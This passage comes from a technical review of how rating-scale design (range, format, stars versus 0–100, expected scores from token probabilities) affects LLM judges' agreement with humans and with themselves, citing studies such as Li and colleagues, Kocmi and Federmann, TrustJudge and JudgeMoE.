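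How much the format matters also depends on the measure. Gondara and colleagues divided the variation across the three judges and three single-answer formats by source. For Somers' D, the format accounts for 72% of the variation and the judge for 26%. For a Spearman correlation over all the answers at once, the format accounts for 10% and the judge for 80%. Somers' D is very sensitive to the many ties in accept-or-reject verdicts, which makes the format seem more important.

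*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* concludes that the model is the dominant source of variation. The bias figures support this, at least without the −3 to 3 scale. Changing the model also reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of comparisons, while changing only the scale reversed it in 40% for sentiment and 53% for toxicity. The error figures support the conclusion less well, because the scale had slightly more effect than the model on sentiment and about the same effect on toxicity. With the −3 to 3 scale included, changing the scale moved the toxicity bias by 0.19 points on average and by as much as 0.93 in one case, compared with an average of 0.15 for changing the model.

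Scale and model also interact. In Fujinuma's coherence results, Qwen2.5-14B is the best of the three judges on 0 to 4 and 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-7B is best on 2 to 6, and Llama 3.1 8B is best on 3 to 7. Among the newer models, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100. Agreement on that task is so high that small differences can move a model several places. Even so, the best model on one scale may not work well with the scale that was best for another model.

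Changing the prompt format does not close large gaps between models. On the SummEval texts in Leiter and Eger's first phase, the best of the 720 prompts gave Nous-Hermes-13B a Kendall correlation of 0.225, while Platypus2-70B reached 0.519 with its best prompt.

A researcher can also combine several judges instead of choosing one. Averaging the scores of three models with the same prompt and scale reduced the size of the bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Averaging one model's scores on three scales reduced it by 25% for toxicity, but mostly by diluting the bad ratings from the −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the reduction was under 5%.

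## The same texts rated on several scales by models and people

If the scale only changed how a judge records its rating, a text that gets 4 out of 5 would get about 80 out of 100. Researchers can check this by having one model grade the same texts on several scales and converting the scores to a common range. They can also have people rate the texts on each scale, as Li and colleagues did, instead of relying on human scores from a single scale.

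### Changing the format, the number of points or the sign

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, one for each combination of three choices:

- The format is continuous, which allows any number in the range, or ordinal, which allows only whole numbers.
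- The range covers 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- The sign is unsigned, as in 1 to 5, or signed with zero in the middle, as in −2 to 2.

They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared only pairs of scales that differ in one choice. They also divided the range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted how many texts moved from one third to another:

| What changes | Average shift | Texts that change category |
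|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Each change moves scores by almost a tenth of the scale and puts about one text in five into a different category.

Rounding explains part of the format effect on short scales. If scores are spread evenly, rounding them to three points shifts them by 0.125 on average and moves 17% of texts into another category. The observed results on three points were similar, with scores shifting by 0.146 and 18% to 20% of texts changing category. On 21 points, rounding should shift scores by only 0.0125 and move fewer than 2% of texts into another category. But the observed shift was 0.078, and about the same share of texts changed category as on three points.

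The rest of the effect may come from the labels. The ordinal prompts with more than three points also describe some of the steps in between, such as "slightly toxic", while the continuous prompts describe only the two ends and the middle. Random variation may also contribute, because the three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the comparison does not subtract how much a model's ratings would change if it rated the same text twice.

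Toxicity ratings were much less stable than ratings for the other two tasks. Depending on the choice that changed, 29% to 40% of comments switched category, compared with 13% to 15% of news sentences and 8% to 10% of film reviews. Models put 47% to 52% of comments in the high third of the continuous signed scales, but only 12% to 22% in the high third of the continuous unsigned scales. The models seem to treat zero as "not toxic" even when the lowest score is negative, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a −3 to 3 scale suits toxicity badly.

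A detailed rubric did not make the scores more stable. More reasoning helped only slightly, reducing the average shift by between 0.006 and 0.016.

Jo and colleagues also compared the scores with existing human labels, and the best scale depended on the task. For sentiment, the three-point ordinal scales had the lowest Spearman correlations, at 0.87 to 0.90, while the best scales reached 0.95. For political leaning, where the only labels are left, center and right, short scales did better. A combined accuracy measure fell from 0.58 with three ordinal points to 0.48 with 21. The political labels are a weak test of the judge because they describe the news outlet, not the sentence.

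### From 0–5 to 0–100

The 16 scales don't include 0 to 100. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested that range and twelve others. GPT-5-mini answered questions from six benchmarks and then graded its own answers on every range. The table compares two of the ranges after converting all scores to 0–100:

| Benchmark | Average on 0–5 | Average on 0–100 | Answers that move by more than 10 points |
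|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 86.5 | 87.8 | 5.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 70.7 | 71.0 | 9.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 77.5 | 78.0 | 7.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.1 | 84.1 | 5.7% |
| Arena-Hard (open requests) | 97.4 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.2 | 82.5 | 24.2% |

The averages barely change except on Arena-Hard, but 244 of the 2,284 answers (10.7%) move by more than 10 points. Rounding alone can't cause this, because whole points on a 0–5 scale are 20 converted points apart and rounding to the nearest one moves a score by at most 10.

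Unusual ranges shifted scores far more. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini most often answered 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100, although its most common score on 0–5 was 5. On average, 81.5% of answers differed by more than 10 points from their scores on 0–100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer mostly fixed the problem for MATH-500, where the share of answers that differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. Star and DA prompts should be less affected because their maximums are familiar and already defined as "perfect".

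How much scores change with the rating scale also depends on the judge model. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of scores moved by more than 10 points with Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% with GPT-5.4 and 99.1% with Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much a judge changes without a new scale

Some of these shifts would happen even if the scale stayed the same. A second study, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured this variation by giving each judge the same prompt twice. It also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to convert them back. If a judge follows the labels, its converted scores should match its original scores as closely as the scores from the repeated prompt do.

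These are the results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, as the share of ratings that stayed exactly the same:

| Judge | Same prompt twice | Scale reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The reversal affects Gemma more than GPT-5.4, although the two look equally robust in the middle column. Gemma almost never changes its answer on a repeat, so nearly all of its changes come from the reversal, while most of GPT-5.4's would have happened without it.

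GPT-5-mini changed a fifth of its SummEval ratings when given the same prompt again, even at temperature zero. It was also the judge in the comparison of the 0–5 and 0–100 scales. If it is as unstable on IFEval, ordinary variation could account for most of the 24.2% of IFEval answers that moved. The smaller figures for the other benchmarks may also be partly or wholly noise.

Averaging the normal and reversed ratings raised agreement with human scores in 13 of 14 tests. For Gemma on SummEval, Kendall's correlation rose from 0.394 to 0.408. Some of this gain may come simply from averaging two answers.

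### Numbers, words and yes-or-no answers

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, compared four ways of answering: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes or no. GPT-3.5 and four open models with seven billion parameters graded texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 texts for each. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha. (Li and colleagues describe this work as comparing scales by Pearson correlation, but it used Pearson only to compare the judges with GPT-4.)

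The models' scores on the 1–5 scale matched their scores on the 1–10 scale better than they matched their ratings on the five agreement labels. Replacing numbers with words therefore changed the ratings more than doubling the number of points did. Yes-or-no answers matched the ten-point ratings poorly on all four qualities.

The more consistent models did not always judge better. Mistral 7B was generally the most consistent, both across scales and over five repeated answers on one scale. GPT-3.5 was less consistent on factuality, but its scores correlated with GPT-4's almost as well (0.54, against 0.56 for Mistral). Averaging a model's five answers often improved its correlation with GPT-4, as with Llama 2 on harmlessness, where it rose from 0.42 to 0.52. These models are old, and GPT-4's scores were used in place of human ratings.

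### Why five points record more changes than two

The number of possible answers affects how often a judge appears to change its verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) kept the scale fixed and reworded the instructions. Its 25 judges graded each item twice with one wording and twice with another. The study then subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between different wordings. The difference is the agreement lost to rewording.

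Rewording reduced exact agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points for yes-or-no questions about factual accuracy, and by 18.1 points for ratings of summary coherence on a 1 to 5 scale.

Most of the gap between coherence and factual accuracy comes from the scale, rather than from coherence being much harder to judge consistently. Suppose a judge gives a summary 4 with one wording and 5 with the other. That counts as a changed verdict on the five-point scale, but not if ratings are grouped into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3). Most of the disagreements on the full scale were moves of a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped the coherence ratings this way, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, which is only about a third more than for factual accuracy. A different dividing line would give a different figure.

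On a 0 to 100 scale the problem would be worse, because a change from 84 to 85 would count as much as a change from 84 to 20. Counting identical scores would make a DA prompt look less stable than a star prompt even if its scores had hardly moved. A fair comparison needs a measure that accounts for the size of each change.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) does this. Li and colleagues use the version for absolute agreement. For $n$ texts and two raters, such as a judge and the average of several people, it is

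$$\text{ICC} = \frac{T - E}{T + E + \tfrac{2}{n}(R - E)}$$

$T$ measures how much the texts' average scores differ, and $R$ measures how much the raters' average scores differ. $E$ measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for both. If one rater is harsher than the other, $R$ rises and the ICC falls.

Suppose people give four texts 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every correlation is 1, because the judge is always exactly one point too low. To find the ICC:

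1. The texts' averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their variance is 1.67, and multiplying by the two raters gives $T = 3.33$.
2. The raters' averages are 3.5 and 2.5. Their variance is 0.5, and multiplying by the four texts gives $R = 2$.
3. The one-point gap explains all the disagreement, so $E = 0$.

The ICC is therefore $3.33/(3.33 + \tfrac{2}{4}\times 2) = 0.77$.

The ICC also depends on how much the texts differ. If people give the four texts 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and the judge is again one point too low on each, the ICC drops to 0.45 because the same error is now large compared with the differences between the texts. For this reason, Li and colleagues also report the average error as a share of the scale. On a 0–5 scale, it is 0.20 in both examples.

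### Twelve people and six models

Li and colleagues chose 25 items from each of six benchmarks, 150 in all. STS-B contains sentence pairs to be rated for similarity, and ToxiGen contains texts to be rated for toxicity. The other four contain responses to moral dilemmas (MoralChoice), answers to factual questions (TruthfulQA), news summaries (SummEval), and answers to open-ended requests (MT-Bench).

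Twelve graduate students rated every item on three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, for a total of 5,400 human ratings. They used the scales in random order and waited about a week or more before rating the same benchmark on another scale, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. Six models rated the same items: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. Both people and models could give fractional scores on all three scales.

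The researchers averaged the twelve human scores for each item, averaged the six model scores, and calculated the ICC between the two averages:

| Scale | People and models | Average error | Agreement among people | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

People and models agree best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. But pooling the benchmarks makes agreement look better than it is on most of them, because the pooled ICC also reflects differences between benchmarks. If both groups give toxicity items low scores and MT-Bench answers high ones, the pooled ICC rises even if they disagree about which MT-Bench answers are best.

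The separate results are more uneven:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| ToxiGen | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale scores highest on four of the six benchmarks, the 0–100 scale on STS-B and the 0–10 scale on MT-Bench. The averages over all six are 0.720 for 0–5, 0.689 for 0–100 and 0.665 for 0–10.

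The SummEval results show why average error matters as well as the ICC. On the 0–5 scale, the average error is nearly the same for SummEval (0.100) and STS-B (0.102), but the ICC is much lower for SummEval (0.582 versus 0.905), probably because scores vary much less from one summary to the next. By average error, 0–100 is slightly better than 0–5 on SummEval (0.097 versus 0.100), so 0–5 comes first on only three of the six benchmarks.

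Some disagreements between people and models are too large for any choice of scale to fix. One TruthfulQA answer says that Michael Cunningham wrote a line in *The Hours*. On the 0–5 scale, the twelve people gave it an average of 3.07 and the models gave it an average of 0.

### How well the models agreed with themselves

The models also graded the full benchmarks, 5,497 items in all, on the three scales. Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common range and calculated each model's ICC with itself. These are the results for three of the models:

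| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| ToxiGen | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| MoralChoice | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.921 |
| SummEval | 0.875 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| MT-Bench | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.479 |

Agreement is high for similarity, toxicity and moral choices. It is lower for all three models on summaries and open-ended requests, and very low for Mistral.

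The scale may not explain all of this variation. The models ran at a temperature of 1, and the table doesn't show how well two runs on the same scale agree. If differences between scales were the main cause, scores on 0–5 and 0–10 should agree better than scores on 0–5 and 0–100. On MT-Bench they agree slightly less, at 0.726 against 0.752 on average, which suggests that much of the variation is random.

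The six models also disagree with one another about summaries. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC for SummEval is 0.573 among the models and 0.930 among the twelve people. The models' disagreement makes it harder to find one scale that suits every judge.

### Is 0–5 the best scale?

Li and colleagues put this conclusion in their title, but the lead over the 0–100 scale is only 0.013. A rough standard error for an ICC between two sets of scores is $(1-\text{ICC}^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.022 for an ICC of 0.853 and 150 items. Both scales use the same items, so the standard error of the lead is smaller, perhaps 0.014 if the two estimates correlate at 0.8, which makes the lead about one standard error.

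A single benchmark with 25 items gives even weaker evidence. The standard error of an ICC near 0.5 is about 0.15, so the 0.053 lead of 0–10 over 0–5 on MT-Bench could easily be chance. The 0–5 scale beats 0–100 on five of six benchmarks, but if the two scales were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen more than one time in five.

The results for individual models are closer still:

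| Judge | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

Three models agree better with people on the 0–5 scale, two agree better on the 0–100 scale, and Llama does equally well on both. The average difference in agreement between the scales is 0.008. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with people is 0.22 higher than Mistral's.

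Li and colleagues also ran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures. Agreement was higher on the 0–5 scale than on the 0–100 scale in five of the eight comparisons, lower in two and equal in one. Gemini's agreement on the 0–100 scale rose from 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.784 at 1.0, a change six times as large as the pooled gap between the scales.

The weak result for 0–10 is more likely to be real, since it trails 0–5 by 0.048 overall and comes last for five of the six models. But it is odd that the middle range did worst. If shorter ranges helped, 0–10 should fall between the other two. The results for male and female annotators suggest another explanation:

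| Scale | Among six men | Among six women | Men and models | Women and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| 0–10 | 0.836 | 0.932 | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

The men agreed much less with one another on 0–10, while the women agreed about as well as on 0–5. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the human raters. With only six men, one or two people who used the scale differently could have caused it. A judge compared with a fixed set of human scores would not necessarily do worse on 0–10. In Stureborg and colleagues' test with single answers from GPT-4, the ten-point scale did best.

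### What this means for stars and DA

In this study, the MT-Bench prompt for the 0–5 scale allows one decimal place, which gives 51 possible scores, whereas a star scale has five. Li and colleagues allowed fractions so that they could vary the range without forcing people or models to round. The models may still have given mostly whole numbers, but the design can't measure the effect of requiring them.

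The study is better evidence about range. With fractions allowed, 0–5 and 0–100 gave almost the same agreement, so the larger numbers in a DA prompt probably do little harm by themselves. If stars and DA differ clearly on some task, the cause is more likely to be the number of available ratings, the labels or the word "stars". Small models may be an exception, since their agreement with people changed a lot when Fujinuma shifted a five-point range.

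Unlike a correlation, the ICC depends on how a researcher converts stars to the 0–100 range. Three stars become 60 if the researcher multiplies by 20, but 50 if one star counts as 0 and five stars as 100. Multiplying by 20 gives higher scores to every rating below five stars, with the largest difference, 20 points, at one star. This could make a star judge look lenient. A researcher who only wants to know which texts are better can avoid the problem by using a rank correlation, but Li and colleagues' comparison of the three scales reports ICC and average error.

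The same people and models used all three scales, so there are nine ways to pair a human scale with a model scale. The published comparison covers only the three matching pairs. The other six, which could be computed from the same data, would show whether the 0–5 scale makes the models' scores better or only makes the human scores easier to match.

Different annotators might also favor a different scale. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with the two groups of people who rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Random error doesn't explain this gap, because the crowdworkers' average scores were reliable. The gap is also many times larger than any difference between scales in Li and colleagues' pooled results.

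## Which numbers judges actually give

A judge that gives most texts a 90 or a 95 on a 0 to 100 scale may distinguish between them no better than it would on a five-star scale. Researchers can check for this clustering by counting how often the judge gives each score. If they also have access to the probability the model assigned to each possible score, they can recover some of the detail that the printed number leaves out.

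### Favorite numbers from 0 to 100

Kocmi and Federmann counted the scores that GPT-4 gave to translations with the DA prompt and the SQM prompt, which adds verbal labels to the same scale:

| Score | DA, with reference | DA, no reference | SQM, with reference | SQM, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 22.8% |
| 95 | 53.3% | 60.6% | 44.6% | 49.4% |
| 90 | 21.3% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 14.5% |
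| 85 | 4.4% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 80 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| All others | 6.1% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| Chance of a tie | 34% | 41% | 29% | 32% |

When prompted for direct assessment (DA) with a reference, GPT-4 gave only 18 different scores. All were multiples of five except 98 and 99, which together made up 1.2% of the scores. Kocmi and Federmann write that more than three-quarters of the scores were 80, 95 or 100, but in their table those three add up to 68%. The three most common scores were 90, 95 and 100, which accounted for 83% of the total.

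The last row is the sum of the squared shares of each score, which is the chance that two translations picked at random have the same score. A judge that gave each of five star ratings equally often would tie 20% of pairs. With the DA prompt, GPT-4 tied about as many pairs as a judge that gave each of three scores equally often. Kocmi and Federmann don't report how often GPT-4 gave each star rating, so the star prompt may have produced more ties.

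Some of these ties are correct, because the expert annotators often found no errors in the translations. But the prompt defines 100 as "perfect meaning and grammar", and GPT-4 rarely gave that score, so it probably gave 95 to many translations in which the experts found nothing wrong.

Stureborg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave to news summaries on a 1 to 100 scale. Most scores were between 70 and 100, and almost none were below 60. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than nearby scores such as 92, with smaller peaks at other multiples of five and ten. People also favor round numbers, and Stureborg and colleagues point out that academic grading rarely uses the range below 60 either. They do not establish why the models score this way.

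### Why system averages still differ

GPT-4's scores still ranked whole translation systems well, and no two systems had the same average. Suppose a judge gives every translation either 95 or 80. System A gets 95 on 70% of 2,000 sentences and System B on 65%, so their averages are 90.5 and 89.75. The standard error of the 0.75-point gap is about 0.22 if the two systems' scores are unrelated, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

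With the same scores, the two systems tie on 56% of sentences, A scores higher on 24.5% and B on 19.5%. A judge that mostly gives two scores can therefore compare systems reliably if the test set is large, but it can't tell which translation is better in most individual pairs.

### Bunching on shorter scales and in newer models

A judge may use every point on a scale without each point having a distinct meaning. ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test of models that answer questions about meetings, used GPT-4 to grade answers from 1 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) reports that comparison with human scores showed only three distinct groups of grades: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A 7 therefore predicted much the same human rating as a 9. Because of this finding, the paper uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for its own judge. The finding doesn't show that a three-point scale works better,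 since a judge limited to three scores may put the boundaries between them in the wrong places.

More recent models also avoid the ends of some scales. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet grade 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The researchers chose about 100 drawings at each level of the 0-to-5 scale. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. Random mistakes alone don't explain this, because the totals would stay even if a judge mistook 0s for 1s as often as 1s for 0s.

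Zhang and colleagues tried showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each score and, separately, removing the medical terms from the prompt. Neither change got rid of the bunching. But grading drawings differs from grading text, and judges of text often bunch their scores near the top instead, as GPT-5-mini did with its own answers.

The counts of scores from 0 to 100 come from 2023 models, but Gondara and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones show the same pattern. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored answers from 0 to 100, two or more tied for first place on 45% of prompts, most of which had four answers. Four unrelated scores would tie for first place only 2% of the time if all 101 numbers were equally likely, and only 36% of the time even if there were just five equally likely numbers. Some of the answers may have been equally good, though GPT-4 seldom tied them.

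A judge can also repeat a number it has just written. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 grade four aspects of a summary in one reply, its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. With GPT-3.5-turbo, agreement with people on coherence fell from 0.400 when the model graded coherence first to 0.368 when it graded coherence last. The DA and star prompts avoid this problem because each covers only one aspect.

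### The expected score

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. (A token is a word, a number or a piece of one.) At low temperature, the judge prints the most likely score and the rest of the information disappears. The expected score keeps it by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

$$E = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

Suppose a judge gives two stories these probabilities and no chance of one or two stars:

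| | Three stars | Four stars | Five stars | Printed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Story B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

Story A's weighted average is $3(0.1) + 4(0.5) + 5(0.4) = 4.3$. The judge outputs four stars for both stories, but it nearly gave A five and B three.

Some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of an explanation. If that share is 0.2, Story A's three probabilities shrink to 0.08, 0.40 and 0.32, and the weighted sum falls from 4.3 to 3.44. Dividing by the probabilities' total, 0.8, restores 4.3. Without this step, a text could lose points just because the judge gave some probability to starting an explanation.

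### Scores that take several tokens

Calculating the expected score is harder on a 0 to 100 scale because many models write 95 as a 9 followed by a 5. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. After a 9, the second digit is 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. After an 8, 5 and 0 are equally likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the two digits gives 0.42 for 95, 0.28 for 90, and 0.15 each for 85 and 80, so the expected score is 89.85.

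If the judge prints 95, the researcher sees the probabilities of the second digit only after a 9, and these alone give a score of 93. To find the probabilities after another first digit, such as 8, the researcher has to put that digit in the judge's answer and run the model again. Scores starting with 1 need an extra step, because the answer could be 1, 10 or 100. With an open model, this only takes more computing time, but many commercial interfaces don't let users fill in part of the answer or see more than a few of the most likely tokens.

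If the judge answers in star symbols, every rating begins with the same star, and the score depends on where the model stops. If the judge sometimes writes "4" and sometimes "four", the researcher has to add the probabilities of the two forms. Asking for a single digit avoids both problems.

If the interface doesn't provide the probabilities, the researcher can average repeated answers at a temperature of 1. Stureborg and colleagues did this because OpenAI didn't provide probabilities for its best models at the time. With one random answer for each story in the example, A would beat B 56% of the time, tie 33% of the time and lose 11% of the time. With the average of ten answers for each story, A would beat B about 97% of the time. If the expected scores differed by only 0.1 instead of 0.6, the researcher would need about 330 answers for each story before the gap was twice its standard error.

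### Does the expected score agree better with people?

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared expected scores with printed ones on pairs of answers whose better member was already known. In one part of the study, four judges graded each answer separately from 1 to 9. A judge earned one point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows the results on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, as a percentage of the possible points:

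| Judge | Printed, after reasoning | Printed, no reasoning | Expected, after reasoning | Expected, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

The expected score did better for every judge, with or without reasoning. Over the whole study, which also included prompts that show the judge both answers, it did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

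Most of the gain came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o printed the same score for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs. Since a tie already earns half a point, breaking the ties should add $17 \times (0.72 - 0.50) = 3.7$ percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0.

For GPT-4o, using the probabilities on a nine-point scale was more useful than lengthening the scale. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced the 1 to 9 scale with 1 to 99, GPT-4o's share of pairs with tied printed scores rose from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy barely changed.

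Reasoning before scoring reduced the benefit of the expected score. After writing a short explanation, the judges put nearly all the probability on one number. On the 1 to 9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 after it. A different explanation might have led to a different score, but the probabilities after one explanation don't reflect this. To include that uncertainty, a researcher would have to collect several explanations and average their scores.

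Removing the reasoning raised judges' accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with expected scores, but only 1.4 with printed ones. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with expected scores, so the small models gained most. The study used one reasoning prompt for each kind of task, and the judges' explanations were short, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length.

### Expected scores and the judge's own choices

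Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combined expected scores with a 100-point scale. They mainly tested whether a judge's scores matched its own choices when it compared the same two answers side by side. A conflict occurs when the judge gives one answer a higher score but doesn't prefer it, or gives both the same score but prefers one. This table shows the share of pairs with a conflict:

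| Judge | Printed, 5 points | Expected, 5 points | Printed, 100 points | Expected, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The study's description of its breakdown suggests that the middle columns show each change added separately to the five-point baseline. If so, each change reduces conflicts by itself, and the two together reduce them most.

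Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better agreement with people. If a judge scores two answers equally but prefers one of them, any score that breaks the tie in favor of that answer removes the conflict, even if a person would have preferred the other. *TrustJudge* also compared the methods' scores with reference scores that people had verified. On the five-point scale, its method's score was closer than the printed score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, so the gain in accuracy was small at best.

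The method's formula applies a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides the results by their total. This is correct for a model's raw outputs, called logits, but the paper defines the values as probabilities, which only need to be divided by their total. A softmax would flatten the probabilities and lower Story A's expected score from 4.3 to about 3.3.

### Five score ranges and six small judges

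In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested rating scales more directly against human scores. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters graded summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translations and answers to requests on scales from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100. Across 30 combinations of a model and a test set, each scale agreed best with human scores at least once. In most runs, expected scores agreed with human scores better than printed scores did.

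These are the highest Spearman correlations that any one judge reached on the two scales the researchers used most:

| Test set | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.469 | 0.566 |
| TopicalChat (dialogue) | 0.468 | 0.446 |
| ROSCOE (reasoning) | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| HelpSteer2 (answers to requests) | 0.409 | 0.385 |
| WMT (translations) | 0.141 | 0.180 |

The ten-point scale did better on summaries and translations, and the five-point scale did better on the other three. The ROSCOE gap looks large, but that set has only 151 examples. The best judge also differs between the two scales on some test sets, so the scale doesn't explain every gap.

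The researchers then chose the scale and scoring method on one set of human-scored texts and tested the choice on another. Across 24 combinations of model and test set, the average correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using expected scores on a 1 to 10 scale and 0.149 for always using them on a 1 to 5 scale. For these judges, a small pilot test would have avoided the weaker 1 to 5 scale but hardly improved on the 1 to 10 scale.

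JudgeMoE combines judges using a small neural network that sets each judge's weight for each text. It raises each judge's probability for a score to the power of that judge's weight, multiplies the results across judges, and calculates one expected score from the combined probabilities. Combining probabilities keeps information about uncertainty that each judge's expected score would lose. On a 1 to 3 scale, a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 has the same expected score, 2, as a judge that puts all its probability on 2.

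In ten test conditions, JudgeMoE had an average correlation of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for the same judges with equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge in each condition. The lead over the best single judge could be chance in those ten, but it was still 0.039 when Liu and colleagues added six more conditions. They also trained versions of the network on less information. The average correlation was 0.263 with only the six judges' printed scores, 0.310 with only their expected scores, and 0.367 with both.

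The method needs texts with human scores for training, and it can do worse than a single judge if the mix of judges is bad. On translations graded from 1 to 5, JudgeMoE reached a correlation of only 0.038, while the best single judge reached 0.141. The researchers attribute this to one weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, although the trained network had given it almost no weight. Retraining with just two judges raised the correlation to 0.165.

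### Correcting for favorite numbers

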